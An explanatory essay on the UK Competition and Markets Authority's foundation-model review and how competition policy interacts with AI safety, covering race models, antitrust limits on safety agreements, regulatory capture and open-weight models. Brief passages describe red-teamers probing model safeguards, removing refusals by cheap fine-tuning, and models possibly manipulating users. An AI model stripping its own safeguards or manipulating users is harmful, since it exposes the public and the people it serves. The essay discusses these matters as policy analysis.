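# Competition policy and AI safety in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's work on foundation models

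## What did the CMA study, and how did safety come into it?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection regulator. Between May 2023 and April 2024 it reviewed the market for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. It looked at who could build them, which firms controlled the computing power and data needed to do so, and how customers might be harmed. It concluded that the market would work best with many competing developers and a continuing supply of open models, which outsiders can download and modify.

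Over the same period, some people concerned with AI safety argued that a government can monitor three laboratories more easily than three hundred, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. If they are right, a regulator that opens up the market may make the most dangerous models harder to control. The CMA's preferences would serve safety as well as competition if that argument is wrong, or if a few dominant firms end up writing their own rules. The CMA did not set out to settle this question, because its review was about markets and it treated most of AI safety as the responsibility of others.

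### The regulator and its powers

The CMA is an independent government department with no minister at its head. Its main duty, set by the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, is to seek to promote competition, both within and outside the UK, for the benefit of consumers. The duty does not mention safety, which comes into the CMA's work only because consumers have an interest in safe products.

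Most of the CMA's powers predate the AI boom. It can act against cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, investigate an entire market where competition seems to be working badly, and enforce consumer law against unfair trading. It also controls mergers, including deals that fall well short of a takeover. As the CMA explained in its decision on *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, it can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, control of that policy in practice, or full legal control. It can review the relationship again if the company moves up to a higher level of control. It has jurisdiction if the target's UK turnover passes a threshold, or if the two companies together have more than a 25% share of supply.

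The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA two new powers. The first is to give a very large firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, if the CMA decides that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that firm and that activity. This regime came into force on 1 January 2025, according to the CMA. The second power is to decide for itself whether a firm has broken consumer law, and to impose penalties of up to 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover. By October 2026, eighteen months after this power took effect, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under it, according to its head of consumer protection (Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*). The CMA had neither power during its foundation models review,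 when the Act was still a bill before Parliament.

### Models, developers and deployers

A developer is a company that builds a foundation model by training it on vast amounts of data. The developer or others can then adapt the model to a wide range of tasks. A deployer is a business that puts a model into a product or service. One firm can be both, like Microsoft, which develops its own models and also puts OpenAI's into its search engine and office software.

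An open model has trained weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that others can download, use and modify. The CMA calls such models "open-source". Its initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), acknowledges that people use the term in several ways. The report emphasises two features, the availability of the weights and a fairly permissive licence, because they are the most directly relevant to competition. It gives Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, as an example. Meta's Llama 2 was a less clear case, since most businesses could use it freely but any app or service with more than 700 million monthly users needed an extra licence.

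Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves. Some use the model only in their own products, as Bloomberg did with BloombergGPT. Others sell access through an online interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and can refuse or withdraw that access.

### From curiosity to "real concerns"

The review began in response to a March 2023 White Paper, a statement of policy in which the government asked existing regulators, including the CMA, to apply five principles to AI. The first was safety, together with security and robustness. The others were openness about how a system works, fairness, clear accountability, and a way for people to contest a harmful outcome and obtain redress.

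The CMA launched its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), set out three themes: competition and barriers to entry in building the models, the models' effect on competition in other markets such as search, and consumer protection. Interested parties had until 2 June to respond.

The CMA published its initial report on 18 September 2023, after hearing from over 70 stakeholders, including developers, deployers, consumer bodies and academics. It described a good outcome and a worrying one, without trying to forecast the market, and asked what would lead to each. In the good outcome, several independent developers compete to produce leading models, some open and some closed. In the worrying one, only a few firms can get the inputs they need, and they offer closed models on unfair terms. The CMA still saw "vibrant competition" in model development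 at that stage, and thought it might be best to leave healthy markets alone. It proposed seven principles to guide the industry.

Over the following months, the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss the report and the principles, and held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, according to its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024). The technical update came out on 16 April 2024, five days after the CMA's shorter update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). In the CMA press release, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA had been "curious" when it started the work but now had "real concerns".

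What worried the CMA was the reach of a few companies that were already powerful in other digital markets. It had found over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. It accepted that independent developers might need such deals to survive. But it also suspected that some firms had structured theirs to stay outside merger control. In the update paper the CMA set out three connected risks to competition:

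1. Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data or expertise, may restrict access to them to protect themselves from rivals.
2. Powerful incumbents may use their hold on consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services.
3. Partnerships among the main players may reinforce or extend the market power they already have.

The seven principles became six, because the CMA folded "flexibility" into "choice", as JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* records. The final list is:

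- **Access:** developers have ready, continuing access to the inputs they need.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains a variety of business models and types of model, both open and closed.
- **Choice:** businesses and consumers can decide how to use foundation models and can switch between them.
- **Fair dealing:** firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as bundling products or favouring their own.
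- **Transparency:** businesses and consumers have the right information about the models' risks and limitations.
- **Accountability:** developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive.

The principles are not legally binding, as the law firm Mills & Reeve pointed out. The CMA urged firms to follow them and kept its legal powers in reserve. Four of the six principles are about competition. The other two, transparency and accountability, are mainly about protecting the people who use the models. Accountability comes closest to a safety rule.

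### Where the CMA put safety

"Safety" here can refer to consumer harm, which falls within the CMA's remit, or to severe risk, which does not. Consumer harm is harm to people as customers, such as when a chatbot gives a buyer false information or a shopper trusts a fake review generated by a model. Severe risk is the risk of large-scale harm, either because somebody misuses a capable model, for instance to attack a power grid, or because people lose control of the model itself.

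From the start, the CMA excluded safety as a subject in its own right but planned to consider it as a quality of something people buy. The first entry under "Areas not in focus" in its launch document is artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) and the wider problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The entry makes an exception for whatever the consumer protection theme already covered. Under that theme, the CMA meant to ask whether market incentives were producing "accurate and safe foundation models" that met businesses' obligations under consumer law.

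In practice the boundary was not entirely clear. The CMA's initial report included phishing emails and deepfakes among consumer harms, though these are cases of criminals misusing a model, on a smaller scale than an attack on a power grid. The CMA also passed on stakeholders' concern that models might manipulate their users, and added that without safety measures they conceivably could. Deception also worries people who fear losing control of AI, but the CMA considered it only as a harm to consumers.

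The CMA deferred on everything beyond that. It wrote twice in the initial report that safety was among the issues for government and other regulators, adding the second time that they were "better placed to address" these issues. But it also wrote that effective competition alone "is not sufficient to ensure good market outcomes", and that safety was one of the things to consider alongside it. It wanted the different areas of policy to develop "in a joined-up way".

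These positions are reasonable but commit the CMA to very little. They leave open what should happen if a safety rule would keep small developers out of the market, or if a more open market would give more people access to a dangerous model. The CMA was more specific about how regulation could harm competition, saying that overly burdensome rules could lead to concentration and become a barrier to entry.

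By April 2024, the CMA still said that safety was not directly within its remit, but it now claimed "an important role to play" in making sure that policymakers understood how safety and competition were connected. It warned again about rules that only large firms could afford to follow, and it backed a House of Lords committee that wanted market competition to be an explicit aim of the government's AI policy. It also argued that safety and competition can support each other, because well-targeted safety measures make customers more willing to trust AI products, and competition gives firms a reason to make those products safer and more accurate.

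That last claim is plausible for consumer harm, because customers can notice that a chatbot keeps getting things wrong and switch to another. It is much weaker for severe risk, because most of the victims may never have been customers. The CMA did not separate the two cases in that passage, and did not discuss whether rivalry might also lead developers to cut corners. It has also used "safety" in the consumer sense in more recent statements. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) told suppliers of such agents to make "the safety, security and interests of their customers" central to design.

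### What followed

Since April 2024 the CMA has mostly followed up on the competition side. It looked into four partnerships and found that none qualified for investigation under the merger rules. The first decision, in May 2024, concerned Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI (UKTN's *CMA says Amazon’s Anthropic deal does not merit further investigation* (2024)). The decision on Amazon and Anthropic followed on 27 September (CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024)); Anthropic's UK revenue and the two firms' combined market share were too small, according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. The decision on Google and Anthropic came on 19 November (CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024)). In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over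 OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. It added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The CMA did take jurisdiction over Microsoft's hiring of staff from the developer Inflection AI, which it cleared in September 2024. It has dealt with AI more directly through its digital-markets powers. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search, a designation that covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but for now excludes the Gemini assistant. In June 2026 it required Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI (CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026)). In October 2026 it proposed the same status for Microsoft in business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). It is also looking at bundling and at rivals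 to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The timetable on the foundation models review's case page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), ends in April 2024 and does not show the further update that the CMA had promised for that autumn. The CMA says that it still monitors AI markets and now builds that work into all its other work.

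## Is AI safer with a few frontier developers or with many?

The CMA's initial report has one short passage on "AI safety and competition", which lists four kinds of safety concern: misuse of models, misinformation, bias and misalignment. The CMA thought enforcing consumer law would probably help with some of these. It added that wider safety regulation might be necessary where competition "has not resulted in sufficient investment into AI safety". Regulation might also have to balance conflicting policy aims, which may arise over open models.

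The CMA presented all this as its own view, citing academic papers for the four concerns and attributing nothing to stakeholders. It did not say how likely underinvestment is or what the extra regulation should require. It also did not discuss how many frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability) there should be. Others have argued about that number. But the CMA did accept that a competitive market can spend too little on safety, which is one premise of the argument for having few developers.

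### Fewer firms to inspect

The first argument for having few frontier developers is that the supervisor has limited staff. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, computing time and help from the developer. An agency with fifty testers can study three developers closely or thirty superficially. With three, it can also get to know each firm's habits and notice when those habits change.

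The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies largely on close relations with a few companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the institute's staff had looked for ways around the safeguards on their models, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Opus 4.

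However, the institute's access to models has a weak legal basis. Developers grant it by agreement, and no UK statute obliges them to hand over a model before release or to withhold it if the test results are bad. The government has been in no hurry to change this. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Labour Party's 2026 conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan were right, these obstacles to development in the UK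 would not give anyone there the power to inspect a model that a company had trained in California and sold to British customers.

A supervisor has less work when there are only a few frontier developers, but their small number gives it no authority over them. A supervisor with a legal right to test ten developers' models would probably be better placed than one that depends on the goodwill of three. Goodwill may even be harder to keep in a concentrated market, because each of three developers knows that withdrawing access would leave the supervisor unable to examine the models of a third of frontier developers.

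### The race to be first

A second worry is that competing developers cut corners. A developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. Each might prefer that all of them spend the extra time, but none wants to be the first to do so.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When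 *e* equals 1, a team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams take precaution *s* and one of them considers trimming its own by a small amount, δ. Its chance of winning goes up by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *es*δ/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added δ to the risk of disaster, which costs it δ/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

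*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or at full precaution, if that figure is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a precaution level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams choose 1/4, and the chance rises to 75%.

This supports the case for fewer developers, but enmity (*e*) has as much weight in the same formula as the number of teams, so four teams with *e* at 1/2 are as careful as two teams with *e* at 1. Adding teams can also lower the danger if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner of a larger field is then likely to be far enough ahead to be careful and still win.

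The assumptions are strong. A single prize goes to the team that finishes first, each team chooses its precautions only once, and there are no customers to lose and no regulator. Real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another, although the single-prize assumption becomes more realistic if the first company to automate AI research widens its lead over the others.

The lack of a regulator matters most, because an enforced legal minimum level of precaution would stop teams from competing by going below it, however many teams there were. The economist Anton Korinek qualifies the race argument in a similar way, saying that competition can harm safety where safety rules lag behind the technology. On that view, the danger comes from this lag, which a government can fix without reducing the number of firms.

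There is at least good testimony that the competitive pressure is real. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. But they feel this pressure in a market that already has only a handful of frontier developers, so going from eight to four is unlikely to reduce it much. Taken to its conclusion, the race argument favours a single developer or an agreement among several.

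### Agreeing on precautions

An agreement is easier to reach among a few developers. There are fewer parties to persuade and monitor for cheating, and each knows that its own defection would probably end the deal. But competition law exists partly to stop small groups of rivals from agreeing to hold back.

In its initial report, the CMA called efforts to make models more trustworthy "encouraging" and gave as an example the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. It also told firms that cooperate with actual or potential competitors to make sure their terms comply with UK competition law, and reminded them that cartel members can apply for leniency. It did not say which safety agreements would be lawful. The Competition Act 1998 exempts some agreements, including those that promote technical progress, if consumers receive a fair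 share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. In October 2023 the CMA published guidance on how that exemption applies to environmental agreements between competitors, which would be an obvious template for guidance on AI safety.

Lawyers have examined the question more closely in the United States. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considered a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar work until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on who makes the decision:

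- If each company pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but with no agreement, there is little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract with each other, there is a considerable risk that a court will treat it as a restriction of output. Courts usually condemn those outright, without weighing any benefits.
- If each company signs separately with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another company, the arrangement may still look like coordination. The companies would have a better argument for asking a court to weigh the benefits.
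- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a US Supreme Court case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The court rejected the argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws. AI developers have still cooperated on safety in more limited ways. Felstead notes that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

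On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. OpenAI's head of global affairs disclosed that his company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal pact that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint", not to any company slowing down on its own.

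Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked for an exemption from the usual ban on rivals working together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes them anonymously and does not give their number. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One mentioned a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

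The leaders of four companies could align themselves in public within a day, but the ease of coordination behind the small-group argument would also help them agree on matters unrelated to safety. Requiring the pause by law would avoid the antitrust problem. It would also remove much of the advantage of having few firms, since a law can bind twenty developers as well as four.

### Who writes the rules?

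American officials suspected that the companies wanted to shut out rivals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that firms seeking new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration called the bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

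These critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms being regulated instead of the public. Concentration makes capture more likely because a company with a large share of the market gains more from a favourable rule, so it can justify spending more on lobbying. It also employs many of the people who understand the technology, so officials are likely to rely on its staff for expertise. In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that capture could happen through lobbying, or simply because officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. The committee wanted outside critics to challenge policy while it was being prepared, and officials to receive more technical training.

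Costly rules can have a similar effect without any lobbying. A testing regime that costs £5 million a year would barely affect Google but could put a start-up out of business. The CMA warned about this kind of harm from burdensome regulation in September 2023 and April 2024, though it did not accuse any company of seeking such rules. In the later warning, it added that intervention should not come at the expense of diversity and choice, which it called "critical to resilience". This is a safety argument of sorts, since a fault in one model does less damage if not everybody depends on it.

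Applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models partly solves the cost problem. The EU's AI Act does this by placing additional obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it. Capture through expertise is harder to fix. The AI Security Institute is exposed to it because it depends on developers' consent for much of what it learns.

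In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business. Ministers said they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for somebody who shared the government's mission and strategic direction. The appointment was bound to raise suspicions because Amazon was one of the companies whose AI partnerships the CMA had examined.

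Ministers' replacement of Bokkerink with Gurr is weak evidence of regulatory capture. The CMA had cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic four months earlier, under Bokkerink. Under Gurr, it gave Google strategic market status in search, which a captured regulator would have been unlikely to do. The episode does show how easily ministers can change a regulator's leadership when they want different priorities. A safety regulator that delayed a popular product might be just as vulnerable, especially if the few firms it supervised were also large investors in the country.

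### Can customers reward safety?

The CMA said that competition and safety can reinforce each other. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. For competition to improve safety, buyers must be able to tell which models are safer, care about the difference, and be free to switch.

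The CMA wrote that competition on accuracy, reliability and safety depends on buyers having reliable information about what they are buying. The limited research it had seen suggested that people struggle to recognise AI-generated content or to tell whether it is accurate, and may not realise how bad they are at it. In one study it cited, people identified deepfakes correctly 42–77% of the time but reported 73–85% confidence in their judgements. The CMA expected people's understanding to improve.

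Businesses are better placed than consumers to compare models and switch between them. A bank choosing a model for customer service can run thousands of trial questions through several models, count the errors and negotiate a contract that lets it leave. It also has legal obligations to its customers, so it bears some of the consequences of a bad choice. Competition among developers probably improves safety in cases like this.

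Competition for customers does much less to reduce severe risk. A bank that tries out a model before buying it will not learn whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid. Some customers may even prefer a less cautious product, since safeguards that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones too. Independent testers such as the AI Security Institute could give buyers the missing information by publishing comparable results for each model, but they could not make buyers pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Somebody other than the customer therefore has to set the standard for severe risk, however many developers the market has.

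## Do open models make AI safer or more dangerous?

Whether open models make AI safer or more dangerous depends mostly on how capable they are. Releasing a modest model for download helps competitors and researchers a lot and gives criminals little that they could not get elsewhere. Releasing a model that could help somebody attack a power grid is riskier, because its developer could not take it back once people had copies. The CMA dealt mainly with markets and consumer harm, where its case for openness is strong.

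### Why the CMA wanted open models

Training a foundation model from scratch is expensive. The CMA cited estimates of $4 million for the computing power behind LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023, and $100 million for a larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG. A company that starts from an open model pays only for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples.

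The CMA's main example was Meta's LLaMA, which was licensed for research only but leaked online in March 2023. Within three weeks LMSYS, an open research group, had fine-tuned it on conversations shared by ChatGPT users to produce Vicuna-13B. LMSYS put Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of that of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. That figure deserves little weight, because LMSYS used another AI model, GPT-4, as the judge and called the exercise "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". The costs are more informative. Fine-tuning Vicuna cost about $300, and researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, also from LLaMA, for $600.

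Open models also limit the prices and terms closed developers can set, since a customer who dislikes them can run an open model instead. The open model need not be as good, because a shop sorting customer reviews or writing product descriptions doesn't need the most capable model. Stakeholders told the CMA that businesses might build a prototype on a closed model, then switch to an open one to save money and avoid relying on a supplier that could withdraw the model.

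By April 2024 developers had released many open models, but GPT-4, which many people still regarded as the leader, was closed. So were Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3, two of the rivals that the CMA named. Stanford researchers had counted more than 120 new foundation models since the previous September, and the CMA reported that 52 of these were open and 21 closed or limited. That count gives a small experimental model the same weight as GPT-4.

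Meta has pressed the CMA to go further through Open Loop, a programme it created and designed. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*, published in February 2025, urged the CMA to encourage businesses to adopt open models. Meta develops the Llama models, so it stood to gain if the CMA took this advice. The report drew on 14 UK organisations, which rated open models easier to develop with than closed ones (4.1 against 3.6) but somewhat harder to staff and integrate. These ratings are weak evidence because only one of the 14 had any experience with fully open models.

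### Degrees of openness

Stakeholders asked policymakers not to treat open and closed as a binary choice. The CMA reproduced a diagram by Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, from her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels:

- **Fully closed:** only the developer can use the model.
- **Gradual or staged release:** the developer widens access in steps, for example by releasing smaller versions first.
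- **Hosted access:** outsiders use the model through a website or app that the developer runs.
- **Cloud-based or API access:** outsiders connect their own software to the model, which stays on servers under the developer's control.
- **Downloadable:** outsiders can take a copy of the model and run it themselves.
- **Fully open:** outsiders also get what they need to study the model and rebuild it, such as its training data and code.

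For competition, each step down the list gives other businesses a little more freedom, but the step from API access to download matters far more than the rest for safety. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can correct a fault for everyone at once, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model altogether. It loses these options when people can download the weights.

Releasing training data and documentation may well improve safety, because they help outsiders find out why a model misbehaves. Many developers publish the weights with little else. This brings most of the risk of openness but gives outsiders only part of what they need to examine the model. The CMA's working definition of "open-source" is based on weights and licences, so it does not distinguish these releases from ones that include training data and documentation.

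A developer may not get to choose how openly its model is released. Meta meant to control who received LLaMA, but the model leaked and anyone could download it. The CMA used the leak to show how open models spur innovation, but it is equally an example of a company permanently losing control of its model.

### Safeguards and scrutiny

When the CMA asked stakeholders how open and closed models differ on safety, one developer said that developers of closed models can build safeguards at several layers and monitor for harm. Bad actors can more easily strip the safeguards from an open model or fine-tune it for harmful uses, and nobody else can monitor a model they run on their own hardware. The CMA did not name the developer, so readers cannot tell whether it had a commercial interest in closed models.

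Safeguards are easier to remove from an open model than from a closed one. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a separate filter over questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter and out of the developer's sight. Only the trained refusals remain, and the user can weaken those by fine-tuning. A research group built Vicuna for $300, and people who want a model that never refuses can make one at a similarly low cost.

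Another stakeholder told the CMA that openness can promote accountability. The developer of an open model cannot watch how people use it, but can publish documentation that lets outsiders scrutinise it. Users then understand the model better and report bad output, which helps the developer improve later versions. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, has argued publicly that outsiders cannot verify many claims about a model's capabilities without access to its weights.

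Both stakeholders have a point, but about different dangers. Scrutiny works well against accidental faults. If users discover that a model gives wrong advice about medicines, the developer can release a better version, and honest businesses will want to install it. Scrutiny does much less against deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can keep using the old version.

Access to the weights also reveals only a limited amount about how a model will behave, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Examiners mostly have to test the model's behaviour, and they may not think of the right test. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House of Representatives warned in a joint report that the behaviour and security of Chinese open models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

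The CMA did acknowledge the risks in 2023. In the short version of its initial report, it said in a single sentence that unconstrained use of open models "could raise some safety concerns". In the full version's passage on AI safety and competition, it wrote that open models may be important for competition but may also help bad actors make scams more convincing, and that consistent quality control and safety measures are hard to maintain when many people can modify a model. Scams and poor quality are consumer harms, and the CMA did not discuss whether the balance of benefits and risks would change for a model that posed a severe risk.

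### How much danger does openness add?

Criminals can already use closed chatbots, search engines and ordinary hacking software. The relevant risk for policy is therefore the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the harm people can do with it beyond what they could have done anyway. A fraudster who can get a persuasive email from a closed chatbot gains little from an open one. The marginal risk is higher where developers of closed models are good at blocking a request and no other tool would work.

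The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The NCSC said the technology made attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. It attributed this largely to the wide availability of such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

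Resellers complicate the case against open models. They sell illicit access to models hosted on somebody else's servers, so some attackers are evidently getting past the controls on closed models too. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route. It did say that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools provided "no new capability". So open models seem to have made familiar attacks cheaper and more common. This does harm, especially to organisations with poor security, but it is not evidence that open models have given criminals a new kind of attack.

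That could change as open models improve. In 2023 stakeholders told the CMA that open models generally performed worse than the best closed ones, and the CMA was unsure whether the gap would last. The best open models are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. The House committees list "near-frontier performance", cost and the freedom to customise among the reasons American companies use them.

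A short lag between closed and open models is good for competition because it keeps pressure on closed developers, but it also gives people less warning of severe risks. Suppose a closed model becomes able to help an amateur break into the control systems of a power grid, and open models are six months behind. Testers would have six months to discover the problem and alert the grid's operators before anybody could download an equivalent. The operators might update their software in that time, but they would be unlikely to replace old equipment across a national network.

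Closed developers may also be unwillingly helping open ones catch up. LMSYS improved Vicuna with conversations from ChatGPT, a closed product. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If the committees are right, open developers can gain some of a model's capabilities even when its owner keeps the weights secret, and they may not copy its safeguards.

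### Do open models spread power?

Open models reduce the largest firms' market power by giving rivals and customers an alternative. They probably also reduce those firms' influence over regulation. A university group that has examined how an open model works can tell officials when a company's technical claims are wrong, which makes regulatory capture through reliance on company expertise less likely.

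Open models are harder to regulate after release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can ask one company to fix it, and the fix reaches every user. With an open model, the regulator would have to find everyone who has a copy. Any important checks on an open model therefore have to happen before release, when the regulator only has to deal with the developer.

One advantage of open models for a supervisor is that the AI Security Institute can download and test them for as long as it likes without anyone's consent. However, it can't start until the model is released to the public, unless the developer grants earlier access.

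The CMA noted that many of the most capable open models came from well-funded firms, such as Meta, Google and Mistral AI, which could afford the computing power and staff. This limits how far open models spread power. One stakeholder said that open development depended on large technology companies continuing to allow it. Mistral released its first models openly in 2023 but put its newest ones under paid commercial licences in 2024. The CMA worried about a pattern of "open first, closed later", in which a developer attracts users with free models and then locks them in.

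Thousands of companies may adapt open models, but only a few can train a strong one from scratch. This could make supervision somewhat easier, because a regulator would have only a few developers to examine before release. It is also a weakness for competition, because those developers can stop publishing their models at any time.

By 2026 American politicians were worried about dependence on China. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, compared Chinese open models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American networks once bought because it was cheap and worked well. They warned that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their examples of companies using Chinese models were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere,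 which owns the coding tool Cursor.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how much Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. At Airbnb, the models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

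The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Alibaba cannot switch off the copies Airbnb already holds, but it could close later versions or charge for them, and the committees believe that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the dependence they created. This is much the same as the CMA's concern about "open first, closed later", except that it also involves a foreign government's strategy.

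The committees also found that much of the use of these models is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely American companies use the models. If researchers discovered a serious flaw in one of them, they could not rely on sales records to find the companies to warn. The chairs nevertheless called for a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, because American developers had yet to match the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility.

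### Which rules should open models face?

The CMA settled on its position in April 2024, after stakeholders warned that disproportionate regulation could threaten open models in particular. It said that open and closed models both carry risks and need effective technical and policy safeguards. It added that the rules should not place "a disproportionate burden" on open models, and that it would be concerned if the market failed to sustain them and customers had less choice as a result.

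This is hard to disagree with, partly because the CMA did not say what the burden should be proportionate to. It could be the developer's ability to comply. A rule that every developer must monitor its users and block abusers would be routine for OpenAI but impossible for anyone who publishes weights to follow, so it would amount to a ban on open models. The CMA was right to object to such rules, at least for models that pose little danger.

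The other answer is the size of the risk. On that basis, a very capable open model should face stricter checks before release than an equally capable closed one, because its developer cannot recall it afterwards. Testers would need to fine-tune it to remove its refusals, as a criminal might, and see what it can then do. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. It exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

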